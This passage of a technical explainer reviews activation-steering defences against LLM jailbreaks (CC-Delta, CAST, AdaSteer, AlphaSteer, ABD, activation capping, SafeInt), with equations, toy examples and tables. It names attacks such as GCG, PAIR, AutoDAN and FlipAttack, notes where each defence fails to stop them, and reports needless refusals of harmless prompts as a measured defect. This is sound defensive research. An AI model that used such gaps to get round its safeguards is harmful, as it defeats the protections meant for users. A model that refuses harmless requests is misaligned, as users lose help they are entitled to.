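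This edit isn't a jailbreak defence by itself, because it only removes refusals and the harmful prompts in the test were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. A defender would want to add a push towards refusal. In the toy example, ablating y moves the alarming but harmless request to (0, 0) and leaves the jailbreak at (3, 0). After a push of (2.5, 0), the model refuses the jailbreak, at 5.5, and answers the harmless request, at 2.5.

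Real activations separate less neatly. When Wang and colleagues both ablated f′ and added the refusal vector in Llama-2-7B, the settings that kept the model relatively safe also made it refuse most OR-Bench-Hard prompts again. Adding the vector also lowered scores on MMLU and a science reasoning test, which ablation alone had barely changed.

### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to look for a cleaner direction. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a short list of features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

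z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The vector z may have over 100,000 entries, but the function σ and training keep nearly all of them at zero. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in activation space, given by a column of W₂. Ideally, a feature represents one recognisable concept, so a defender could strengthen refusal without changing anything else.

Early results were discouraging. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked at which features were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a single request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. They raised candidate features one at a time, chose the one that increased refusals most reliably, and held it at a constant high value.

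| Phi-3 Mini | Undefended | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's MMLU answers, so refusals didn't cause the drop in accuracy. The model gave more wrong answers and chose option C far too often. When they steered a feature linked to Western philosophy, accuracy fell by as much or more. This suggests that holding a feature at a high value disrupts the model, whatever the feature represents.

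Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, got a better trade-off with a method called CC-Delta. Instead of looking for features that accompany a refusal, they look for features that a jailbreak changes. The selection works as follows:

1. Run the model on a harmful request alone, then on a jailbreak that contains the same request word for word.
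2. In both runs, average each feature over the tokens of the request only, and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since they probably reflect the jailbreak's format.
4. Keep features that shift consistently in one direction, according to a statistical test corrected for the large number of features.
5. Rank the rest by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and take the top n.

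The defence then multiplies the average shift Δ by a strength α and adds the result back to the selected features. This restores, on average, what the jailbreak removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks weakened all the top 25 features. These features are not very interpretable. The first concerns legal limits on speech, but others respond to Java code or the drinks market.

A token's activation depends only on the text before it, so this selection provides no training signal from a GCG suffix, which comes after the request. Assogba and colleagues trained on five attacks that embed the request in a template. They tested on 12 attacks, including rewritten requests, and separately on PAIR.

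The table compares CC-Delta with CAA, which adds an ordinary average difference between plain requests and jailbreaks to the same layer. Each method uses the safest setting that kept the loss on each of three utility measures (MMLU, instruction following and fluency) within a limit. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of the answers. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B under PAIR, where CC-Delta's advantage was especially large.

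| Largest loss allowed on any measure | CC-Delta: safety / average utility | CAA: safety / average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.3 / 84.5 | 17.3 / 84.5 |
| 10 points | 32.0 / 79.6 | 18.3 / 80.7 |
| 25 points | 66.7 / 71.4 | 18.3 / 80.7 |
| 50 points | 88.8 / 63.9 | 40.2 / 59.5 |
| No limit | 99.8 / 30.0 | 98.2 / 21.0 |

With losses limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised safety on the 12 other attacks by 7 to 17 points on four models, and CAA raised it by 0 to 14. MMLU fell by less than three points, but instruction following fell by 7 to 9. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly raised safety by 6 to 11 points with almost no loss, and on Llama it scored higher than CC-Delta did at this limit (77.3 against 74.1).

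The ablations suggest that how features are selected matters more than the autoencoder alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing whole prompts instead of just the request's tokens worsened the trade-off, and so did ranking features by the size of their shift without the statistical filter. With both changes, fluency and MMLU scores collapsed. But restricting CAA to the request's tokens made it ineffective, so the selection seems to depend on the sparse features too. Assogba and colleagues ran these tests only on the model where CC-Delta had the largest lead over CAA.

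It's hard to say exactly why CC-Delta does less damage than O'Brien and colleagues' method. CC-Delta shifts tens or hundreds of features by amounts measured from real jailbreaks, while the other method forces one feature to a high value. But CC-Delta also uses different autoencoders, later layers and other models. The limit on losses also guarantees a decent MMLU score at the stricter settings. MMLU can miss severe damage, too. At CC-Delta's strongest setting on the 12 attacks, Llama's MMLU score fell only from 68.2 to 64.4, but its fluency score was zero.

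### What a cleaner direction can and cannot fix

CC-Delta uses an autoencoder, but Assogba and colleagues show that its edit reduces to adding one precomputed vector, h′ = h + v. Every prompt gets the same v, as in Jailbreak Antidote.

Suppose the later layers refuse when a weighted sum of the activation, g·h, exceeds a threshold. After the edit, the sum is

g·(h + v) = g·h + g·v

The second term is the same for every prompt, so changing v can change how far all the scores rise, but not their order. In the toy example, removing the alarming-wording part from the push leaves (3, 0). The jailbreak then scores 6 and the alarming harmless request scores 7, so the model still refuses both. This would explain why Joad and colleagues' 11 directions gave such similar results.

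A cleaner vector can still reduce other kinds of damage, because two vectors that raise the refusal score equally may disturb fluency, arithmetic or instruction following by different amounts. CC-Delta's advantage over CAA is largely that it does less of this damage. A real model's computation after the edit is also nonlinear, so the same vector may affect some prompts more than others. On OR-Bench, CC-Delta's compliance with harmless requests fell more slowly than its instruction following or fluency as safety rose, so a well-chosen vector may do better than the simple formula predicts.

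But when a harmless request is closer to refusal than a jailbreak is, the defender needs an edit that treats the two prompts differently. Ablation does this to some extent, because it removes more from activations that extend further along the unwanted direction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier indicates that it is needed, and other defences calculate how strongly to steer from the prompt's activations.

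## How can the strength of steering depend on the prompt?

A fixed refusal vector pushes harmless requests towards refusal along with the jailbreaks. A defence can avoid this by using the prompt's activations to set the steering strength. In the earlier toy example, suppose it adds (3, 1.5) only when x, the harmfulness coordinate, is above 2. The model then refuses the jailbreak at (3, 0) and still answers the question about killing a Python process at (0, 4). But the defence depends on measuring harmfulness correctly, and many jailbreaks work by disguising it.

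### Steering as a switch

The simplest rule is all or nothing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call their version CAST. It uses a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the push:

h′ = h + f(s)·α·v, where s = cos(h, proj_c h)

The strength α is fixed. The projection proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, so s measures how closely the activation lines up with c. The function f equals 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 3/5, or 0.6. A rule that steers above 0.5 would steer this prompt, and a rule that steers above 0.7 would leave it alone. (The software also applies tanh to the projection, which Lee and colleagues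 say makes the score more predictable.)

To find c, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens, centred the results and took the direction of greatest variation. They then searched over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison for the rule with the highest F1 score on these prompts:

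F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts the rule steers, FP is the number of harmless prompts it steers, and FN is the number of harmful prompts it does not steer.

For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when s at layer 7 is below 0.048. Harmful prompts can score lower than harmless ones because c comes from centred activations, while the test uses uncentred ones. CAST runs the test once, as the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v in later layers for every token of the answer.

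The test set had 450 new harmful requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions. These are four of the seven models:

| Refusals, harmful / harmless | Undefended | Always steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |

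The switch removes nearly all the needless refusals and keeps most of the useful ones. The refusal rates on harmful prompts may be somewhat inflated, because any answer containing a word such as "harmful", "illegal" or "consequences" counted as a refusal. But the same rule was applied to the undefended models, so it can't explain most of the improvement.

### When the switch is wrong

A switch can wrongly steer a harmless prompt, which gets the full push towards refusal, or miss a harmful one, which reaches the undefended model. The table allows a rough estimate of both error rates. If the prompts that CAST misclassified were otherwise typical, it missed about 19% of the harmful prompts on Hermes 2 Pro and steered about 1.5% of the harmless ones.

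Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more harmful prompts, and vice versa. The F1 score gives the two errors equal weight, and Lee and colleagues computed it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, whereas most chatbots receive mostly harmless ones. If 10 prompts in 10,000 were harmful, a switch with Hermes's error rates would steer about 8 of them and 150 harmless prompts. An operator might therefore want a stricter rule for when to steer than the one with the best F1 score. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method that steers towards constructive alternatives as well as refusals, also prioritises avoiding false alarms, because needless steering makes the model less useful.

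The threshold also has to be refitted for each model. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

Lee and colleagues' test was fairly easy because its harmful prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks, and few Alpaca instructions sound alarming. Zhao and colleagues argue that CAST struggles with jailbreaks because jailbreak prompts produce activations similar to those of harmless prompts.

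Harmless prompts can also be unlike the Alpaca instructions used to fit CAST. When Sheng and colleagues fitted CAST to three models, all three scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had solved 81% of one set without the defence, but most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of its CAST threshold. The fitting procedure only has to separate harmful requests from Alpaca instructions, so it doesn't control which side maths problems fall on.

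This failure probably depends on the particular fit. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) fitted CAST to the same Llama model, and the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. MMLU includes maths questions, so a switch that treated maths in general as harmful should have lowered the score much more.

CAST lets operators combine conditions. For example, the model could refuse any prompt that matches either a hate speech vector or a legal advice vector. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

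### Steering as a dial

With a switch, a prompt just past the threshold gets the same push as a blatantly harmful one, and a prompt just short of it gets nothing. AdaSteer replaces the switch with two adjustable strengths:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ_c v_c

The vector vᵣ pushes towards refusal and v_c towards compliance. To set the strengths, Zhao and colleagues measure the prompt along two directions. The rejection direction runs from the average harmful prompt that the model answered to the average harmful prompt that it refused. The harmfulness direction runs from the same starting point to the average harmless prompt that the model answered, so despite its name it points away from harm. A prompt's position along a direction d is

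position = (h − μ)·d

where μ is the average activation of the harmful prompts that the model answered.

The AdaSteer paper describes two regularities, which it calls laws. Under the rejection law, the further a prompt lies from the refusal end of the rejection direction, the more strongly AdaSteer has to steer the model to make it refuse. Under the harmfulness law, jailbreaks lie closer to the harmful end of the harmfulness direction than harmless prompts do, so AdaSteer should steer the model more strongly towards compliance on prompts nearer the harmless end.

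Each law becomes an equation of the form

λ = w·position + b

In an invented example, if the rejection line had slope w = −0.05 and intercept b = 0.1, a prompt at position −4 would get a strength of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. At +2, the strength would be −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, giving no push toward or away from refusal. At +4, it would be −0.1, which pushes away from refusal. AdaSteer also sets upper and lower limits on each strength, because extreme values can make the model's output break down. Zhao and colleagues call the fit logistic regression, but the equation they print is a straight line, without the S-shaped curve that logistic regression would apply to the result.

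To fit the rejection line, they steer harmful prompts that the model answers at various strengths and record the strength that makes it refuse. To fit the compliance line, they steer harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses and record the strength that makes it comply. The four jailbreak templates in their validation set, which they use for tuning, come from the same list of popular jailbreaks as AIM, a role-play prompt in the test set. AIM is therefore a less independent test than the other attacks.

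### How AdaSteer behaves in practice

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal strength is a linear function of the prompt's position, with a slope of −0.02 and an intercept of −1.2, limited to values between 0.08 and 0.22. The strength therefore changes only between positions −64 and −71. Every prompt above −64 still gets the minimum strength of 0.08.

Harmless test prompts averaged between −41 and −51, so most got a refusal strength of about 0.08. AdaSteer pushes even these prompts towards refusal and relies on the compliance push to cancel this. The average compliance strength was 0.22 to 0.32 on three harmless test sets and −0.11 to 0.10 on the jailbreaks. These figures are approximate because some of the published averages lie outside the published limits. One of them, a refusal strength of −0.21 for AIM, is probably a sign error.

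The rejection direction alone couldn't have identified the harmless prompts. GCG prompts averaged −26 along it, closer to refusal than the harmless prompts were. Along the harmfulness direction, the jailbreaks averaged between −13 and −26 and the harmless sets between +6 and +18, so the groups are much easier to separate.

Although AdaSteer measures two directions, it may push along only one. Zhao and colleagues define the compliance vector as

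v_c = d_R(d_R·d_H)

where d_R is the rejection direction and d_H the harmfulness direction. The part in brackets is a single number, so v_c is just d_R multiplied by that number. If the software follows this formula, AdaSteer adds a single direction at each layer, with a strength that depends on two measurements.

The table shows results for versions of AdaSteer with one of the pushes removed, and for another version that replaced the compliance vector with a reversed refusal vector. Each cell gives three percentages: attacks stopped, alarming but harmless prompts answered, and the AlpacaEval win rate.

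| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.1 / 94.4 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 95.0 / 50.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 / 50.0 |
| Full AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.8 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |
| No refusal push | 39.6 / 98.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 96.6 / 48.8 | 56.6 / 88.7 / 50.0 |
| No compliance push | 91.6 / 74.4 / 45.7 | 92.9 / 79.6 / 36.4 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 33.1 |
| Reversed refusal vector | 92.1 / 95.2 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 / 48.1 | 91.4 / 96.6 / 46.0 |

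Without the compliance push, Llama failed to fully answer about a quarter of the harmless prompts, even though the refusal strength still varied with the prompt. So on Llama and Qwen, AdaSteer's ability to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones comes largely from the harmfulness measurement. The reversed refusal vector did almost as well as the compliance vector, as expected from the formula. On Gemma, the compliance push alone raised the share of attacks stopped from 30% to 57%, probably because its strength is negative for jailbreaks, which turns it into a push towards refusal.

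There is no comparison with a version that keeps both vectors at constant strengths, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the strengths and how much from choosing good vectors.

The harmfulness law also looks weak on Qwen. Jailbreaks averaged between 40 and 55 along the harmfulness direction and harmless prompts between 37 and 43, so the ranges overlap. The model refused every AIM prompt, although these prompts got about the same average compliance strength as the harmless prompts in XSTest (0.31 and 0.30). Zhao and colleagues attribute the good results on Qwen to further tuning on the validation set, so the laws explain less convincingly why the defence works there.

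AdaSteer also worked on smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5. It raised the share of attacks stopped from 24% to 80% on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 94% on the 14-billion-parameter model. The smallest model still answered about half of the ReNeLLM prompts.

### Steering with a matrix

AlphaSteer doesn't set a strength for each prompt. Its matrix Δ turns the activation into a steering vector:

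h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the same for every prompt, but Δh should be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

Sheng and colleagues deal with the harmless prompts first. Let H_b be a matrix with one harmless prompt's activation in each column. Its null space is the set of directions perpendicular to all of those activations:

xᵀH_b = 0

To find these directions, they compute H_bH_bᵀ, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix however many prompts there are. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding eigenvalue measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. An eigenvalue of zero means that none of them extend in that direction at all. Collecting the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues in a matrix U gives the projection

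P = UUᵀ

Multiplying by P removes everything outside the null space, so PH_b = 0. If Δ = WP, then ΔH_b = 0 for any W, so W can be chosen to deal with the malicious prompts.

Let H_m hold the activations of malicious prompts, and let R be a matrix with r in every column. The best W minimises

‖WPH_m − R‖² + α‖WP‖²

The first term penalises steering vectors that differ from r, and the second discourages large entries, which could overfit the examples. Setting the gradient to zero gives an exact solution:

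W = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ means the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that all the harmless ones lie in the plane of the first two axes. Their third coordinate is always zero, so the null space is the third axis, and P keeps only the third coordinate. If the malicious training example is (1, 0, 2) and α is zero, the solution works out as

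Δ(x, y, z) = (z/2)·r

| Activation | Steering vector before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | r/2 |
| (1, 0, 2) | r |

In this example too, AlphaSteer varies its strength by degree, pushing activations harder the further they lie outside the harmless plane. With α = 1 instead of 0, the push on (1, 0, 2) would shrink to 0.8r.

The method guarantees no steering only for harmless prompts whose activations lie within the directions present in the harmless sample. If the sample contained no poetry, for example, a harmless request for a poem with the activation (1, 0, 1) would get half the refusal vector.

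The guarantee also applies to any harmful prompt whose activation lies in the harmless plane. A jailbreak at (2, 3, 0) gets no push, and raising λ doesn't help because it multiplies a push of zero. The plane extends without limit, so it includes points such as (50, −80, 0) that may be nothing like a harmless prompt's activation.

AlphaSteer can also subtract the refusal vector, which pushes the model away from refusing. An activation at (1, 0, −2), for example, gets −r. This happens because Δ is linear, so reversing the part of an activation that lies outside the plane also reverses the push. A switch can't do this because it only adds the refusal vector or leaves it out. If a new kind of jailbreak had activations on that side of the plane, AlphaSteer would make it more likely to succeed.

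### Which eigenvalues count as zero?

The example has an exact null space because the harmless activations leave one dimension empty, which is unlikely with real data. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, mostly from Alpaca, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have only 4,096 dimensions. With more samples than dimensions, the activations will generally have at least a small component in every direction, so no eigenvalue will be exactly zero.

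But most of the eigenvalues are very small, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. For Llama, this leaves about 1,638 directions for harmless prompts and about 2,458 in which AlphaSteer can detect malicious prompts.

The guarantee is therefore approximate. In the three-dimensional example, a typical harmless activation would be more like (1, 1, 0.1), which would get 5% of the refusal vector. On Llama, the directions reserved for harmless prompts captured between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of harmless test activations, depending on the layer. A remainder of 4.1% of the squared length is about 20% of the length (√0.041 ≈ 0.20), which isn't negligible. Even so, the steering vectors were much shorter for harmless prompts than for malicious ones.

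The 60% cut-off is a compromise, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Attacks stopped | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49% | 92.4% | 81% |
| 10% | 82% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 92% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 78.0% | 33% |

A higher cut-off lets the matrix use more directions, but more of them also contain information about harmless prompts. The results barely change between 30% and 60%, so the exact choice isn't critical.

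The size of the harmless sample matters more. With only 3,000 harmless prompts, Llama answered 58% of XSTest instead of 91%, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48% to 38%. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports better utility when estimating the null space from more harmless activations.

The sample doesn't need to include every subject, though. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths problems from it, Llama's maths scores didn't fall, and the largest drop on any model was 4 points. Much of the model's internal representation of maths problems evidently overlaps with that of ordinary instructions.

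### AlphaSteer's other ablations

Adding the same refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the attacks on Llama, but the model then answered only 4% of XSTest prompts. With the matrix, 92% of the attacks were stopped and the model still answered 91% of XSTest prompts, so the selectivity comes from the matrix rather than from an unusually good refusal vector.

Raising the steering strength, λ, made the model refuse more jailbreaks and barely affected its performance on harmless tasks. Different attacks needed very different strengths. AdvPrompter, which uses a second language model to write adversarial suffixes, failed 99% of the time at λ = 0.1. Against one version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters or words, the defence stopped 2% of attempts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5. A slightly harder attack of this kind might therefore need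 a setting above the default.

Sheng and colleagues also tried computing the push with a small neural network, which is more flexible than the matrix they fitted by linear regression. The network stopped slightly more attacks, at 93%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell sharply to 64%. They think the network overfitted.

AlphaSteer raised the average share of harmful prompts refused from 58% to 98% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 63% to 94% for one with 3 billion. Average performance on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points for the 1-billion model and 0.6 points for the 3-billion model. The largest model tested with AlphaSteer has 9 billion parameters.

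The matrix takes more compute to run than a single vector because it has almost 17 million entries for each edited layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is still small compared with the model. Fitting the matrix took 90 seconds, while refusal fine-tuning on the same amount of data took 20 minutes.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Canesse and colleagues gave all three methods a more demanding test. For each of four models, they started with 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. A language model then wrote 19 harmful and 10 harmless variants of each prompt. Half of the harmless variants kept the original request's structure, and half reused its alarming words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts answered.

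| | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

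With AdaSteer, Gemma refused as many harmful prompts as it did with the fixed vector and answered three times as many harmless ones. This is good evidence that steering should depend on the prompt. But none of the three methods did well on every model, since Llama refused at least a quarter of the harmless prompts with each of them.

AlphaSteer's needless refusals on Llama came mostly from prompts structured like harmful requests, not from prompts with alarming words. The limits of its guarantee may explain this, because if the harmless sample contains few such prompts, their activations will extend into directions that AlphaSteer treats as signs of harm. Adding harmless prompts structured like common attacks to the sample might fix this, but the protected region would then also include more of what those attacks have in common.

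In Canesse and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points on Llama but by about 10 on both Mistral and Gemma, so the claim that it leaves harmless prompts almost untouched does not hold for every model. CAST lost at most 3.4 points on any model, probably because it does not steer at all when a prompt doesn't trigger the switch.

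## Can activations be confined to, or moved back into, the region where a model refuses?

CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary how strongly they push each prompt towards refusal. Other methods define a region of activation space where the model refuses or behaves safely, and edit an activation only enough to keep it there or bring it back. Some cap the size of every coordinate, while others learn a boundary or a correction from examples.

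### Capping every coordinate

Gao and colleagues found that jailbreaks shift activations out of the cluster that plain harmful requests form. They can't measure the edge of that cluster directly, so their defence, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), limits each coordinate x separately:

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

Here μ is the average coordinate at that layer, computed from 400 harmful requests in AdvBench. The function keeps every edited coordinate within α of μ. The table shows the function's effect on three values when μ is 0.

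| Original value | α = 3, β = 1/3 | α = 3, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.99 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Gao and colleagues intend the function to leave an ordinary value unchanged and pull in an extreme one, and the settings in the first column of results do this. With β = 1, the ordinary value nearly triples, and with the settings in the last column it roughly halves. The function's slope at the mean is αβ, so values near the mean stay almost unchanged only if αβ is about 1.

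Gao and colleagues write that a larger β widens the range of values that the function barely changes, but this is true only while αβ is below 1, because raising β then brings the slope closer to 1. Above 1, a larger β magnifies small values even more. If the defender keeps αβ at exactly 1, a larger β narrows the range. In that case, the function changes distances from the mean of up to about 0.4/β by less than 5%. That limit is 1.2 for β = 1/3 and 0.4 for β = 1.

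Gao and colleagues start their search from the settings in the last column. They don't publish the final values, so it's unclear whether the finished defence leaves ordinary coordinates unchanged.

The function also contains very little information about harm, because it uses the same centre and limit for every coordinate it edits, whatever the shape of the harmful cluster. Gao and colleagues found that under 40% of jailbreaks fell inside the ball that holds 80% of the harmful activations, and that ABD raised this share to 100%. They report this test only for jailbreaks, but squeezing coordinates towards a common value would pull many harmless activations into the ball too.

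### Searching for layers and settings

ABD has four settings for each layer: whether to edit it at all, α, β, and the share of coordinates to edit. Gao and colleagues choose them by maximising

J = w·DSR + (1 − w)·(1 − n/L)

where DSR is the share of validation attacks that fail, n is the number of edited layers and L is the total number of layers. One version of the paper sets w at 0.7. In a 32-layer model, each extra layer then costs 0.3/32, or about 0.009, so it has to raise the DSR by at least 1.3 points to be worth adding.

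The search is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It tries some random settings, splits them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and estimates how common each setting is in each group. It then tries settings that are common in the high-scoring group and rare in the low-scoring group, and updates the estimates.

The score doesn't include any harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues use the number of edited layers as a rough measure of the damage to ordinary answers, so even a two-layer edit that made the model refuse everything would score 0.98 out of 1.

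The search also relies on noisy measurements. Each trial starts with 15 harmful requests, so a single request changes the DSR by almost 7 points. The sample grows, to at most 50, only if the DSR reaches 90%. All the requests carry the same GCG suffix, which Gao and colleagues optimised for one step. In a later test, the undefended Vicuna-7B stopped 87.5% of attacks with a shared GCG suffix. If the validation prompts were equally weak, good and mediocre settings would have had similar DSRs, making them hard to distinguish.

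The search selected layers 5 and 12 for Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 for Llama-2-7B-chat. Gao and colleagues take this to confirm that low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. But the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on and all the others off, so on Llama-2 it kept the starting layers. On Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers, it selected nine. Gao and colleagues count six of these as early or intermediate, including layers 26 and 29.

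### What the 98% figure covers

Gao and colleagues report an average DSR of over 98%. Their main test used 50 requests for each combination of model and attack:

| DSR, undefended → ABD | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 100% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| GCG | 50% → 100% | 4% → 100% |
| AutoDAN | 98% → 100% | 6% → 44% |
| PAIR | 72% → 92% | 30% → 76% |
| DeepInception | 74% → 100% | 10% → 58% |
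| Average of the four attacks | 73.5% → 98% | 12.5% → 69.5% |

Only Llama-2 comes close to the headline figure of "over 98%". It averages exactly 98% over the four attacks and 98.4% with the plain requests included, and the headline figure probably comes from the second average.

MBZUAI, the university where most of the team works, applies the figure more broadly. Its *How jailbreak attacks work and a new way to stop them* (2025) lists four models and reports that ABD stopped 98% of attacks. The results for the other two models don't support this either, since ABD stopped 36% of AutoDAN prompts on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 74% on Vicuna-13B.

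In a larger test on Vicuna-7B, ABD stopped about 98% or more of the prompts from four attacks that add a suffix to the request and 92% of PAIR prompts, but only 21% of AutoDAN prompts. The average over the six attacks was 84%, compared with 44% for the undefended model.

Gao and colleagues think ABD does worse on Vicuna because the model has had less safety training, which leaves its safety boundary unclear. Gao told MBZUAI that ABD won't perform well on a model with no safety mechanisms at all. The main test partly supports this, as ABD removed 49 of the 53 successful attacks on Llama-2 but only 114 of 175 on Vicuna.

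Weak safety training can't fully explain the AutoDAN result, though, because Vicuna with ABD refused every plain request and every GCG prompt in the same test. Another possibility is that ABD mainly disrupts suffixes. The search tuned it on a GCG suffix, and such suffixes are easier to disrupt than AutoDAN's long, fluent prompts. Computing μ from harmless prompts instead could test this. If the defence worked just as well, its success would have little to do with the region that harmful requests occupy.

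The scoring may also make ABD look more effective than it is. An answer counts as a refusal if its first 128 tokens contain any phrase on a list that includes "As an" and "I'm just". Both could easily appear in a role-play that gives harmful instructions. Wu and colleagues removed "I'm an" and "I'm just" from a similar list to prevent such mistakes.

ABD does little damage to ordinary answers, at least on Vicuna-7B. On 1,000 varied instructions from the Just-Eval benchmark, the average quality score went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, too small a change to count as an improvement. The time per query rose from 2.29 to 2.30 seconds. Gao and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which is an important gap because ABD is tuned to maximise refusals.

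### A floor along one direction

It's also possible to limit activations along a single meaningful direction and leave all the others alone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. Its defence, called activation capping, sets a floor τ along this direction:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, an activation at (0.5, 4) moves to (2, 4), while one at (3, 4) doesn't move. ABD's smooth function doesn't leave any range of values exactly unchanged.

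The researchers tested activation capping on persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply. In their earlier tests, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. If the success rates before capping were similar to those in the earlier tests, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still worked.

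They set τ at the 25th percentile of a large collection of responses that included many role-plays. That value is close to the average for the normal assistant character, so the floor probably shifts many ordinary answers too, though most only slightly. They also appear to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests they report, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, much deeper than ABD's. This suggests that low layers aren't always the best place to confine activations, though it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' measurements, because the attacks and edits are different.

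### How SafeInt moves a jailbreak

SafeInt learns a correction instead of imposing a fixed limit. It edits only the last token of the prompt, at layer 12:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The matrix U has a small number of rows, r, which pick out r directions in activation space. Uh gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, Wh + b gives their replacements, and Uᵀ maps the difference back to activation space. The edit is called low-rank because it changes the activation only along those r directions.

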